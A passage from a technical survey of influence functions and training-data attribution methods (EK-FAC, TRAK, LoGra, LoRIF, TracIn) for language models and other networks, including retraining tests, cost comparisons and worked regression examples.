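The Gauss–Newton Hessian G is not only safer to invert than H but also easier to estimate. For language models and other classifiers with cross-entropy loss, G equals the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[u uᵀ],

where u is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn at random from the model's own predictions. Averaging over many such gradients therefore gives an estimate of G without any second derivatives. The substitution discards the curvature that arises because the outputs are not really linear in the parameters.

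A variant called the empirical Fisher matrix needs less computation because it uses the real training labels, so the same gradients can be used for both the curvature and the scores. However, it can approximate the curvature poorly. In the three-point regression, the Fisher matrix for targets with unit noise equals the true Hessian, 4.67, while the empirical version is 5.79. If the data were only (1, 1) and (2, 2), the line y = x would fit perfectly, so every training gradient would be zero. The empirical Fisher matrix would therefore be zero, although the true curvature would be 2.5. It may also understate the curvature for other models that fit their training data closely.

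### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Even G is far too large to store. A single linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so the part of G for this layer has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take up more than a petabyte.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) compresses this block by using the structure of the gradient. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. For one token (a word or piece of a word), let a be the vector of inputs to the layer and d the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is dᵢaⱼ. The entry of G for two weights is then an average over products of four numbers, which K-FAC splits into two averages:

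E[dᵢ dₖ aⱼ aₗ] ≈ E[dᵢ dₖ] · E[aⱼ aₗ] = Sᵢₖ Aⱼₗ.

The block is approximately A ⊗ S, where the Kronecker product ⊗ replaces each entry of A with a copy of S multiplied by that entry. The two factors are 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with 34 million entries in total, which take up 134 MB. Inverting them separately gives the inverse of the whole block. If V is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged as a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, multiplying it by the inverse gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

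To make this saving, K-FAC ignores any curvature that links weights in different layers and treats a layer's inputs as independent of its output gradients. The independence assumption can cause large errors. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with input a = 1 and output gradient d = 3 on half the tokens, and a = 3 and d = 1 on the rest. The correct average of a²d² is 9, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages of a² and d², which gives 5 × 5 = 25.

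EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version that Thomas George and colleagues proposed in 2018, fixes part of this error. It first finds the eigenvectors of A and S, which form the columns of two matrices, Q_A and Q_S. Pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S gives 16.8 million directions for the layer's weights. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be the product of two eigenvalues. EK-FAC measures it instead, as the average squared component of the gradient in that direction, and stores the results in a 4,096 × 4,096 table Λ. The layer's part of s is then

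Q_S [ (Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) ÷ (Λ + λ) ] Q_Aᵀ,

with the division done entry by entry. The calculation rotates the gradient into the new directions, divides by the damped curvature and rotates back. In the one-weight example, EK-FAC gives the correct value of 9. In a real layer it corrects the curvature along each direction but still ignores curvature between them.

The correction raises the storage for this layer to 50 million numbers, three times the number of weights in the layer. Bao and colleagues calculate that this ratio rises to 5.25 for layers four times wider on one side than the other, which are common in language models.

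A layer's gradient on a passage of text is the sum of contributions from all its tokens. For a passage of 512 tokens, the curvature is 512 times that of one token if the contributions are independent, and 512² times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as if the tokens were independent but measured Λ from the full sums, so Λ also accounts for dependence between tokens along the chosen directions.

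"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" applies EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. To reduce computation, it covers only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. For the largest models, it also splits each layer's matrices into blocks. In tests on small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response function about as well as LiSSA did, and was orders of magnitude faster over several queries.

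Bao and colleagues' timings also show the advantage of a reusable approximation. EK-FAC took 70 minutes to prepare and then 3.6 seconds per query. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with those from conjugate gradients, compared with 0.52 for LiSSA. Covering only the MLP layers and leaving out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, lowered EK-FAC's correlation to 0.52, a noticeable drop in this small model. These correlations measure agreement with another approximate solver, so they are weak evidence of how well the scores predict retraining.

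### Sharing the cost of training gradients

EK-FAC makes s quick to compute but doesn't reduce the computation needed for the training gradients. One of two remedies Grosse and colleagues tried was to search the corpus with a version of BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, and compute influence scores only for the 10,000 best matches to each query. This misses influential texts that share few words with the query. Bao and colleagues instead choose candidates by comparing numerical representations of their meaning with that of the query. This doesn't depend on exact wording but still assumes that influential texts resemble the query.

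The other remedy was to process many queries together. The program computes each training gradient once, compares it with the vectors s for all the queries, and discards it. Those vectors take up a lot of memory, so Grosse and colleagues compressed each layer's part of s to a matrix of rank 32, which takes 262,144 numbers for the 4,096 × 4,096 layer instead of 16.8 million. This had a negligible effect on the scores and let them keep hundreds of queries in memory. A new set of queries still requires another pass over the training texts to recompute the gradients, because reading saved full gradients from disk would be slower.

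### Random projection in TRAK

If the gradients were much smaller, saving them would be worthwhile. TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced, shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train M models, each on a random subset of the data.
2. For each model, compute the gradient of the log-odds f = log(p / (1 − p)) on every example, where p is the probability of the correct answer.
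3. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a short vector φ with k entries.
4. Compute φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_z (1 − p_z), where the rows of Φ are the short vectors for all the training examples.
5. Combine the results by averaging over the models, and optionally set small scores to zero.

The log-odds f simplify the problem because cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + e^(−f)) for any number of classes. If f is also approximately linear in the parameters, training the network amounts to fitting a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients. Pregibon's 1981 formula for leaving out one example then applies. Park and colleagues dropped two terms from the formula, including the leverage correction, after finding that they made little difference. The resulting score estimates how far the query's log-odds would fall if the example were removed from the training data, so a positive score again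 means the example helped.

Randomly projecting each gradient to k = 8,192 dimensions shrinks the gradients on a million examples from 4 petabytes to about 33 GB for each model. Park and colleagues used between 1,000 and 20,000 dimensions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projection roughly preserves dot products. The typical error in the cosine between two gradients is about 1/√k, or 0.011 for 8,192 dimensions. This error matters little when two gradients are closely aligned, but a true cosine of 0.001 is too small to detect.

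Projection also slightly changes what the score measures. TRAK inverts the curvature after projecting it, so the score describes a model whose parameters can move only within the k chosen directions. The score omits any influence that requires movement in another direction.

For a model with 300 million weights and 1,024 output dimensions, the random matrix would take up more than a terabyte of storage. Park and colleagues' software generates each entry as it is used and never stores the matrix.

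The ensemble is a larger obstacle for language models. Averaging over M models reduces the effect of training randomness, but it takes M times as long as training one model and computing its gradients. Park and colleagues used 10 models in one experiment and 100 in others. They suggest using several checkpoints from a single training run when more runs would take too much compute. On Bao and colleagues' small model, TRAK took 18.6 hours to prepare and then 0.05 seconds per query. Its rankings were almost unrelated to those from conjugate gradients, though the comparison is not entirely fair, since TRAK averages over several models while conjugate gradients describes one.

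### LoGra and structured projection

TRAK computes each full gradient before shrinking it. Choe and colleagues avoid this with LoGra, which uses the same structure as K-FAC. Since a layer's gradient is a sum of products of inputs a and output gradients d, one can project a and d separately and multiply the results:

Σ (P_in a) ⊗ (P_out d), summed over tokens.

For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, P_in and P_out might each reduce 4,096 numbers to 64. The products of these two sets of 64 numbers form a 64 × 64 matrix, so the program stores 4,096 numbers per example for this layer. The two projection matrices have about half a million entries in total, while an unstructured matrix with the same output size would have 69 billion. Choe and colleagues estimate that for a model with 8 billion parameters, the structured projection takes about 1 GB and the unstructured one 128 TB.

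The implementation adds three small matrices beside each layer: P_in, a middle matrix filled with zeros, and a third that applies P_out during the backward pass. The zeros leave the model's outputs unchanged. The gradient with respect to the middle matrix is exactly the projected gradient, so ordinary training software can compute it.

Choe and colleagues explain why so small a part of the gradient can be enough by comparing projection with damping. They assume that a gradient's typical component along an eigenvector of H grows with the square root of the curvature there. Dividing by the curvature then gives every direction about the same weight in the undamped score. Damping almost removes the directions whose curvature is far below λ, so dropping them changes the damped score little. This is a reason to keep the directions of greatest curvature, which a purely random projection does not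 do. LoGra can therefore build P_in and P_out from the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's A and S.

On Llama3-8B-Instruct, with a billion tokens of training data, LoGra reached up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC and used up to five times less GPU memory. LoGra saves the gradients in one full pass over the data and reuses them for every query, whereas EK-FAC recomputes them each time. The benefit is therefore greatest when there are many queries.

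### Low-rank storage in LoRIF

Once the gradients are on disk, reading them becomes the slow part. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoGra spent 96% of its query time loading gradients in a test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Keeping more gradient dimensions improves the scores but makes the files larger.

LoRIF compresses the projected gradients a second time. It replaces each layer's small matrix with the product of a column and a row, so a 64 × 64 matrix takes 128 numbers to store instead of 4,096. This introduces some error, but a layer's gradient on one example is often close to a sum of a few such products. The storage saved allows a much larger projection. Li and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of storage, a large projection with heavy compression gave better scores than a small projection with light compression.

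LoRIF also simplifies the curvature matrix, which it builds from the training gradients and real labels, as in the empirical Fisher matrix. It finds the r directions in which the training gradients vary most and computes the curvature only in those directions. It treats the curvature in all other directions as zero, so their contributions are divided by the damping term λ alone. LoRIF therefore still counts these directions, and gives them more weight than the full matrix would. With r = 0, the scores are plain dot products.

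Li and colleagues compared LoRIF with LoGra on Olmo3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using 2.2 million fine-tuning examples. LoGra needed 1,639 GiB of storage and took 782 seconds to process a batch of queries, while a small version of LoRIF needed 81 GiB and took 36 seconds. To compare quality, they trained the model for one more step on the highest-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query text rose. It rose by 0.50% with the small version of LoRIF and 0.55% with LoGra, a difference within the margin of error. A larger version of LoRIF, which needed 647 GiB, achieved 0.99%. This test measures how much the examples help when the model trains on them again, which is different from the effect of removing them.

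LoRIF also scored higher than the other method, with less storage, on Apertus-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was tested with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. But both methods still require the initial gradient pass. This took about 68 hours on one GPU for Olmo3-7B, with texts cut to 1,024 tokens, and at least 180 hours on two GPUs for Apertus-70B, with texts cut to 512. Pretraining datasets are far larger. At the 0.30 MiB per example of the larger Olmo3-7B version, a billion texts would need about 300 terabytes of storage.

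### Comparing gradients directly

The simplest approximation is to leave out the Hessian and rank the examples by the dot product of the gradients, g_qᵀ g_z. A common variant uses cosine similarity instead, which stops examples with very large gradients from appearing influential for every query. Both methods avoid the need to choose a damping value and any error from a poor curvature estimate, but they don't correct for curvature.

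With saved gradients, leaving out the Hessian saves almost no time. On Olmo3-7B, plain dot products between gradients took 781 seconds per batch and LoGra took 782, because both methods had to read the same files. Computing LoGra's curvature matrix added less than 14 minutes to about 68 hours of preparation. Dot products were also worse than LoGra at predicting the results of retraining on GPT-2 small.

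Comparing the model's internal representations of two texts takes much less computation because it needs no gradients. Li and colleagues used the last layer's representation of the final token, which took 17 GiB and 7 seconds per batch on Olmo3-7B. This measures whether the model represents two texts similarly, but no derivation connects that similarity to the effect of removing one of them from training.

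### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data

Most chatbots are trained in at least two stages, pretraining and then fine-tuning on a smaller dataset. The standard formula has only one training loss, so it does not describe how a pretraining text affects the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning replaces the output layer, for example to classify texts, the finished model has no pretraining loss to differentiate.

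Bao and colleagues connect the stages by assuming that the fine-tuned parameters minimise

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²,

where L_ft is the fine-tuning loss and θ_pt are the pretrained parameters. Removing a pretraining example shifts θ_pt slightly, and the penalty passes part of that shift on to the fine-tuned model. The score is then proportional to

g_qᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ g_z,

with g_q from the fine-tuned model and g_z from the pretrained one. Differentiating the objective shows that a fraction α/(h + α) of the original shift survives in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h. Where the fine-tuning data leave the parameters free, the whole shift survives. Where they constrain the parameters strongly, almost none does. (The published formula omits the constant factor α, which changes the size of the scores but not their order.)

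Bao and colleagues use EK-FAC for both matrices. To check the assumption that the two models are close, they compared two pairs of public models and found that fine-tuning had moved the weights by at most 8% of their length. This supports treating the change as small. However, fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so α does not correspond to anything in the actual training run.

In a test of tracing known facts to their source sentences, the two-stage scores beat the single-stage ones when damping was very small, but the advantage nearly disappeared at a damping of 10⁻⁴. Bao and colleagues also tried the method on dolly-v2-3b, a model of about 3 billion parameters, which had answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article said fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that a similar cookie existed in Kyoto in the 19th century. A high score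 therefore does not mean a document supports the model's answer.

### Choosing a method in practice

Until recently, researchers often had to write their own code to use these methods on large models. Among earlier libraries, dattri offers many methods but has benchmarks only up to the size of GPT-2 small, while Kronfluence runs K-FAC and EK-FAC on models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI that offers many of the methods through one interface. The library lets users combine different curvature matrices, projections and ways of normalising gradients. It also includes methods that follow the training run itself and TrackStar, a projection method for pretraining data.

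Users can handle the training gradients in two ways. They can save them to disk, with an optional index that finds the largest dot products approximately without checking every example. This suits projects with many queries or queries not known in advance. Alternatively, they can fix the queries first, read through the training data once and keep only the scores. This needs little storage and no compression, but any new query requires another pass through the data. Quirke and colleagues timed gradient collection on models with 160 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, using up to 16 GPUs.

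Developers who control the training can also reduce the number of parameters involved. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each layer. At rank 32, the 4,096 × 4,096 layer has 262,144 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. If the fine-tuning run changed only these parameters, the gradients can be restricted to them without discarding anything. The saving does not apply to pretraining, which changes all the weights.

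Bergson can also trace behaviours that have no target text. The user has the model write several answers to the same prompt, and a second model grades each answer for the behaviour. The query gradient combines the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities, weighted by their grades relative to the group average. The user can then estimate which training examples encouraged a tendency such as flattery, although the result depends on the grader's judgement.

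The table compares the main methods. The storage figures exclude the model and the training texts. The per-example and per-batch figures come from Li and colleagues' test on Olmo3-7B. A single query would take almost as long as a batch, because most of the time is spent reading the files.

| Method | Main approximation | Storage | Cost of a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | Stops before reaching the exact solution | A few vectors the size of the model | Repeated passes over the training data, then all training gradients |
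| LiSSA | Cuts off a series and samples the Hessian | A few vectors the size of the model | Often thousands of Hessian-vector products, then all training gradients |
| EK-FAC | Ignores links between layers; measures curvature only along fixed directions | About 3 to 5.25 times the weights it covers | Matrix multiplications, then all training gradients, which a batch of queries can share |
| Two-stage EK-FAC | Adds a penalty that links fine-tuning to pretraining | One set of EK-FAC matrices per stage | As for EK-FAC, usually on a preselected set of texts |
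| TRAK | Treats the log-odds as linear; projects gradients at random | 33 GB per model for a million examples at 8,192 dimensions | One query gradient per model, then a search of the saved vectors |
| LoGra | Projects each layer's inputs and output gradients separately | 0.75 MiB per example | 782 seconds per batch |
| LoRIF | Compresses LoGra's matrices and simplifies the curvature | 0.04 to 0.30 MiB per example | 36 to 470 seconds per batch |
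| Gradient dot product | Leaves out curvature | 0.75 MiB per example with LoGra's projection | 781 seconds per batch |
| Representation similarity | Uses no gradients | About 8 KiB per example | 7 seconds per batch |

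## Retraining tests of scores computed from the finished model

A fast approximation is useful for attribution only if its scores predict the effect of removing data and retraining the model. In a retraining test, researchers compute the scores, remove one or more training examples, retrain, and compare the measured change in the query loss with the predicted change. This section covers tests of endpoint methods, which compute scores from finished models and ignore the training steps that produced them.

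A strong correlation is good evidence even for a network that violates every assumption of the derivation. A weak one is harder to interpret, because training randomness limits how well even perfect scores can do. Let S be the variance of the true effects across removals, N the variance that randomness adds to one measurement, and R the number of runs averaged per removal. The highest correlation that perfect scores can reach is about

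√( S / (S + N/R) ).

If N is 100 times S, the limit is 0.10 with one run per removal and 0.58 with 50.

Each run also requires training the model in full, so researchers use small models or test only a few removals. Many save time by continuing from the trained parameters (a warm start), so the change they measure includes the effect of the extra training.

### Early checks on small models

Koh and Liang began with a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They picked a test image that the model misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest scores in either direction, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

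They then trained a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST. The network had not reached a minimum after 500,000 steps, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured effects of removing each image and training for 30,000 more steps. The test was favourable because it used a warm start and only the images with the largest predicted effects.

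Koh and Liang also tested influence scores on a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative does not exist. The scores greatly overestimated the effects of removing the 100 most influential training images. Recomputing the scores for the same trained classifier with a smoothed version of the loss gave a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual effects.

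### The dispute over fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether the result for the small network extended to larger ones. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because a network for it is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the scores of the top sixth of the training points with the results of warm-start retraining. With one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the layer from 8 to 50 units, and it also fell considerably when they increased the depth to eight layers.

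For larger networks, they removed the 40 highest-scoring training images one at a time and retrained for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
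| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Correlations were generally lower for larger networks. Weight decay did not always raise them, and on CIFAR-10 three of the five networks had higher correlations without it. With only 40 removals, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.3, so the lowest figures are compatible with no relationship.

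On the small network, the scores predicted the effects of the top 100 images well but were much less accurate for images near the 30th percentile of influence. Even among the top images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image.

The largest experiment used a ResNet50 and the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. For each of two test images, Basu and colleagues removed 50 photographs one at a time, and every correlation between the scores and the measured effects was below 0.15. When they continued training with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A shift of that size could easily obscure the effect of a single photograph, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence about whether the scores were right. They suggested measuring the effects of groups of photographs instead.

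In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random initialisations. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, and noted that the earlier work had reported no significance tests. However, they computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. Fitting the last layer on fixed inputs is a convex problem, so their experiment could miss errors from the earlier layers.

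On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation between predicted and actual changes only for a small fully connected network. They attributed the other networks' results to the retraining procedure. During warm-start retraining on MNIST, the test loss jumped sharply, which suggests that the model had left the minimum around which the scores were computed. They also criticised rank correlation as a measure, because it was 0.85 for both an Iris network and an MNIST network, although the predictions were close to the actual changes only for Iris.

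Bae and colleagues had meanwhile proposed the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as a better target than retraining for influence estimates on neural networks. The table gives their rank correlations on MNIST for each target.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
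| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The scores had essentially no relationship with the results of retraining from scratch. This differs from the earlier results, probably in part because Bae and colleagues removed 20 examples at random instead of the most influential ones. Most random examples have tiny effects, which are hard to measure and rank.

Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations to retraining from a warm start, whereas Bae and colleagues found a substantial gap between the two procedures. Both groups found that weight decay generally brings scores closer to retraining results, but Bae and colleagues saw no strong relationship between network depth and any of their five sources of error.

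### Random subsets and better curvature

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) avoids some of these problems, because the effect of removing a large random part of the data is much easier to detect than the effect of removing a single image. In Park and colleagues' tests on image and text classifiers, TRAK scored higher than earlier endpoint methods. With a handful of trained models, it matched methods that required thousands. But good results on classifiers do not guarantee good results on other kinds of model, as EK-FAC's low LDS on Pythia-14M showed.

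One possible reason for low scores is that methods such as EK-FAC simplify the Hessian too much. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested this using networks small enough for the full Hessian to be computed, trained on 1,617 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the data and trained 50 networks on each half, for a total of 5,000 training runs. Averaging the 50 runs for each half removed most of the training randomness.

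More accurate curvature estimates generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian did about as well as the Gauss–Newton approximation or better, followed by Gauss–Newton without the links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The next table shows how much of the total fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC came from each simplification in an eight-layer network. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

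| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton version | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignore links between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Restrict each layer to EK-FAC's fixed directions | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Drop EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The negative figure means the LDS rose slightly at that step. After 1,000 epochs the methods differed less, so the percentages in the last column are shares of a smaller total.

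Early in training, the Gauss–Newton replacement caused most of the drop in LDS, although it accounted for only 3.5% of the total error in the matrix calculations. A small error can therefore lower LDS much more than a large one if it affects directions that matter for the query. By the end of training, ignoring the links between layers had become the most harmful simplification. Those links were also stronger in deeper networks, which is a concern for large language models because EK-FAC ignores the links there too.

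These networks were tiny, and Hong and colleagues discarded directions with very low curvature instead of using damping, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. Results from fine-tuning are less clear. Sindlinger and colleagues cite tests by Quirke and colleagues in which EK-FAC matched leave-one-out effects more closely than TrackStar, a projection method. They also cite work by Jaburi and colleagues in which EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity often performed equally well.

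### Removing the evidence for a grammatical rule

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive language-model retraining test covered here. They studied how a model learns a grammatical rule from sentences that do not directly show it. They trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, varying only the random initialisation.

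The queries were pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and the ungrammatical "Even Bill would ever complain". For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, the researchers used EK-FAC to score how strongly each training sentence supported the model's preference for the correct version. They divided each score by a measure of the training gradient's size so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate. After filtering out direct examples of the phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model from scratch with the same initialisation and data order.

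For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs more than removing the random ones, for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra drop, averaged over the five models, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that BM25 keyword matching ranked highest also lowered accuracy less than removing the high-scoring ones, so shared vocabulary cannot explain the result.

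The effect was also specific to the phenomenon. Removing the high-scoring sentences for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those for another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3. The selected sentences often shared part of the relevant grammatical structure. For example, the sentences selected for a rule about reflexive pronouns after a relative clause included one with a reflexive but no relative clause.

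In the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them at random also did less damage than removing the high-scoring indirect evidence. This doesn't show that direct examples are unimportant, because the removals left between 13% and 87% of them in the corpus, and a model could still learn the rule from those.

This is strong evidence that EK-FAC can find a large group of sentences that together affect the model's behaviour, even when the model is retrained from scratch. Dai and colleagues say explicitly that it does not validate the predicted size of the effect, and it also doesn't show that the scores rank individual sentences correctly. The largest drops tended to occur where the original models were least accurate, so some removals may have disrupted a fragile preference tied to the test's sentence templates.

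Training all 275 models for the validation took about 5,700 hours on H100 graphics processors, while computing the attribution scores took 190 hours on the less powerful L40S. Dai and colleagues did not have the resources to run the same test on larger models. They cite a finding by Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry that training data tend to affect small and large models in similar ways, which gives some reason to expect the result to hold at larger scale.

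### Why sums of scores miss group effects

Adding up scores can badly understate the effect of removing related examples together, as the regression with a second copy of (3, 6) showed. The formula predicts that removing both copies will lower the slope by 0.170, but it actually falls by 0.783. The formula also predicts that removing the other two points will raise the slope by 0.170, but it actually rises by 0.217.

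The predictions are equal in size because the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero at a minimum of the training loss. The predicted effect of removing any group is therefore exactly the opposite of the predicted effect of removing everything else, a symmetry that actual retraining doesn't have.

Samyadeep Basu, Xuchen You and Soheil Feizi proposed a correction in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2020). They add the second derivative of the parameters with respect to the weight on the group. For a quadratic loss, expanding the path this way gives

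Δθ ≈ Δ₁ + H⁻¹ H_U Δ₁,

where Δ₁ is the ordinary estimate for the group and H_U is the group's share of the Hessian. The extra term accounts for the curvature that disappears with the removed examples. For the two copies of (3, 6), H⁻¹H_U is 18/23, so the estimate improves from −0.170 to −0.303. It is still far from −0.783, because the exact answer is an infinite series in which each term is 18/23 of the one before. Two terms are enough only when the group contributes a small part of the curvature.

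Heo and colleagues argue that this correction is unreliable for neural networks, because the trained parameters may not change smoothly as the weight changes. They note that Basu, You and Feizi themselves found it less accurate on non-linear models. Heo and colleagues' own correction uses the curvature of the query loss instead, and it ranked groups more accurately when both were compared with retraining.

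Their correction also shows which pairs of examples interact. In logistic regression with two classes, the interaction between two examples is the product of their prediction errors and a measure of how similar their inputs are. Two similar examples with the same label provide overlapping evidence, so removing both raises the query loss by more than their separate scores suggest. Similar examples with different labels interact in the opposite way, because together they help locate the boundary between the classes.

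Choosing training data by influence scores can work worse than choosing at random if the scores ignore interactions between examples. Heo and colleagues found this when they used standard influence-based selection to choose instruction-tuning examples for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so each additional one contributes little. Discounting examples that overlapped with those already chosen gave better results than random selection and the best results of any method on five of seven tasks.

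### Curvature error and linearisation error

These experiments support endpoint methods most strongly for regularised logistic regression and for finding large, influential groups of training examples in small networks. The evidence that these methods can predict how one ordinary example affects a network trained from scratch is weak. Noisy measurements explain only part of this result, because the scores also disagree with retraining results when the random choices are fixed.

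Better curvature estimates would remove only part of the error. For the Iris network trained without weight decay, the researchers used the exact Hessian with slight damping, and the correlation was still only 0.51. Hong and colleagues found that increasing network depth lowered the LDS even for scores based on the full Hessian.

Bae and colleagues' five-step breakdown showed that, for single removals, most of the difference between predicted and measured effects arises because the formula approximates the PBRF, whereas the test measures a new training run. Linearisation is not the main problem here either. MAGIC also makes linear predictions, but it differentiates through the training run itself and comes much closer to the measured effects.

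Linearisation error matters more when large groups of examples are removed. A more accurate Hessian cannot fix it, because a first derivative contains no information about how the removed examples interact. Bae and colleagues found that the gap between warm-start retraining and retraining from scratch also grows with the share of data removed.

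## Methods that differentiate through the training run

Trajectory methods treat training as a sequence of updates to fixed initial parameters. Each update depends on the weights of the examples in its batch, so the final parameters do too. The chain rule gives their derivative with respect to those weights wherever training stopped, so these methods, unlike the endpoint formula, don't assume that training has reached a minimum. The loss can also have other minima, because the derivative describes the path that this run took.

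Suppose training in the three-point regression starts from a slope of 0 and takes three steps with a learning rate of 0.1, each using all three points. The slope reaches 1.394, short of the best value of 1.643. Repeating the steps without the gradients from (1, 1) gives a slope of 1.384 and lowers the loss on the query (2, 2) by 0.014. The endpoint formula, applied at 1.394, instead predicts that removing (1, 1) would raise the loss by 0.044. The point (1, 1) pulls the slope up until it passes 1 and down afterwards. The formula uses only the final gradient, so it leaves out the earlier upward pull, which had the larger effect in this short run.

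### Adding up gradient products with TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced the simplest trajectory method, TracIn. If each update uses a single example, one can record how far the query loss falls at that update and assign the whole fall to that example. The ideal score for z is then

Σ [ ℓ(q, θ_t) − ℓ(q, θ_{t+1}) ], summed over the steps t that use z.

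These scores, summed over all training examples, equal the total fall in the query loss during training. But this version requires the query to be known before training starts. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) adds that this version's assumptions of single-example batches and plain gradient descent are unrealistic, since training on one example at a time would be far too slow.

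TracIn therefore uses an approximation. A step on z with learning rate η changes the parameters by −ηg_z, which lowers the query loss by about η g_qᵀ g_z. A batch gradient is the average of its members' gradients, so each example gets its own share. The practical version evaluates the products only at saved checkpoints:

**TracIn score = Σᵢ ηᵢ g_q(θᵢ)ᵀ g_z(θᵢ).**

On a small network for handwritten digits, the first-order estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss at each step. Pruthi and colleagues also mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer, and finding wrong labels is easier than predicting the effect of removing an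 image.

TracIn does not try to estimate the leave-one-out effect. When two training examples are duplicates, removing either one alone can have a negligible effect, but TracIn gives both a share of the improvement, which Pruthi and colleagues consider an advantage. A more serious difference is that TracIn ignores what happens after each update. In the three-step regression, it gives (1, 1) a score of +0.145. Both (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on the line y = x, so the contribution of (1, 1) to each update lowers the loss on (2, 2) at that step. However, its early contributions leave the final slope further above 1 than it would otherwise be, which raises the final loss.

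### Following a change through later updates

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, had already proposed a method that accounts for later updates. They imagine a second training run with the same starting parameters and the same batches, but without the gradients from z. Let δ_t be the difference between the parameters of the second run and those of the actual run before step t. When a batch of b examples includes z, leaving out its gradient adds (η_t/b) g_z to the difference. At every later step, the two runs have slightly different parameters and therefore slightly different gradients. To first order, the gradients differ by H_t δ_t, where H_t is the Hessian of the loss on that batch, so

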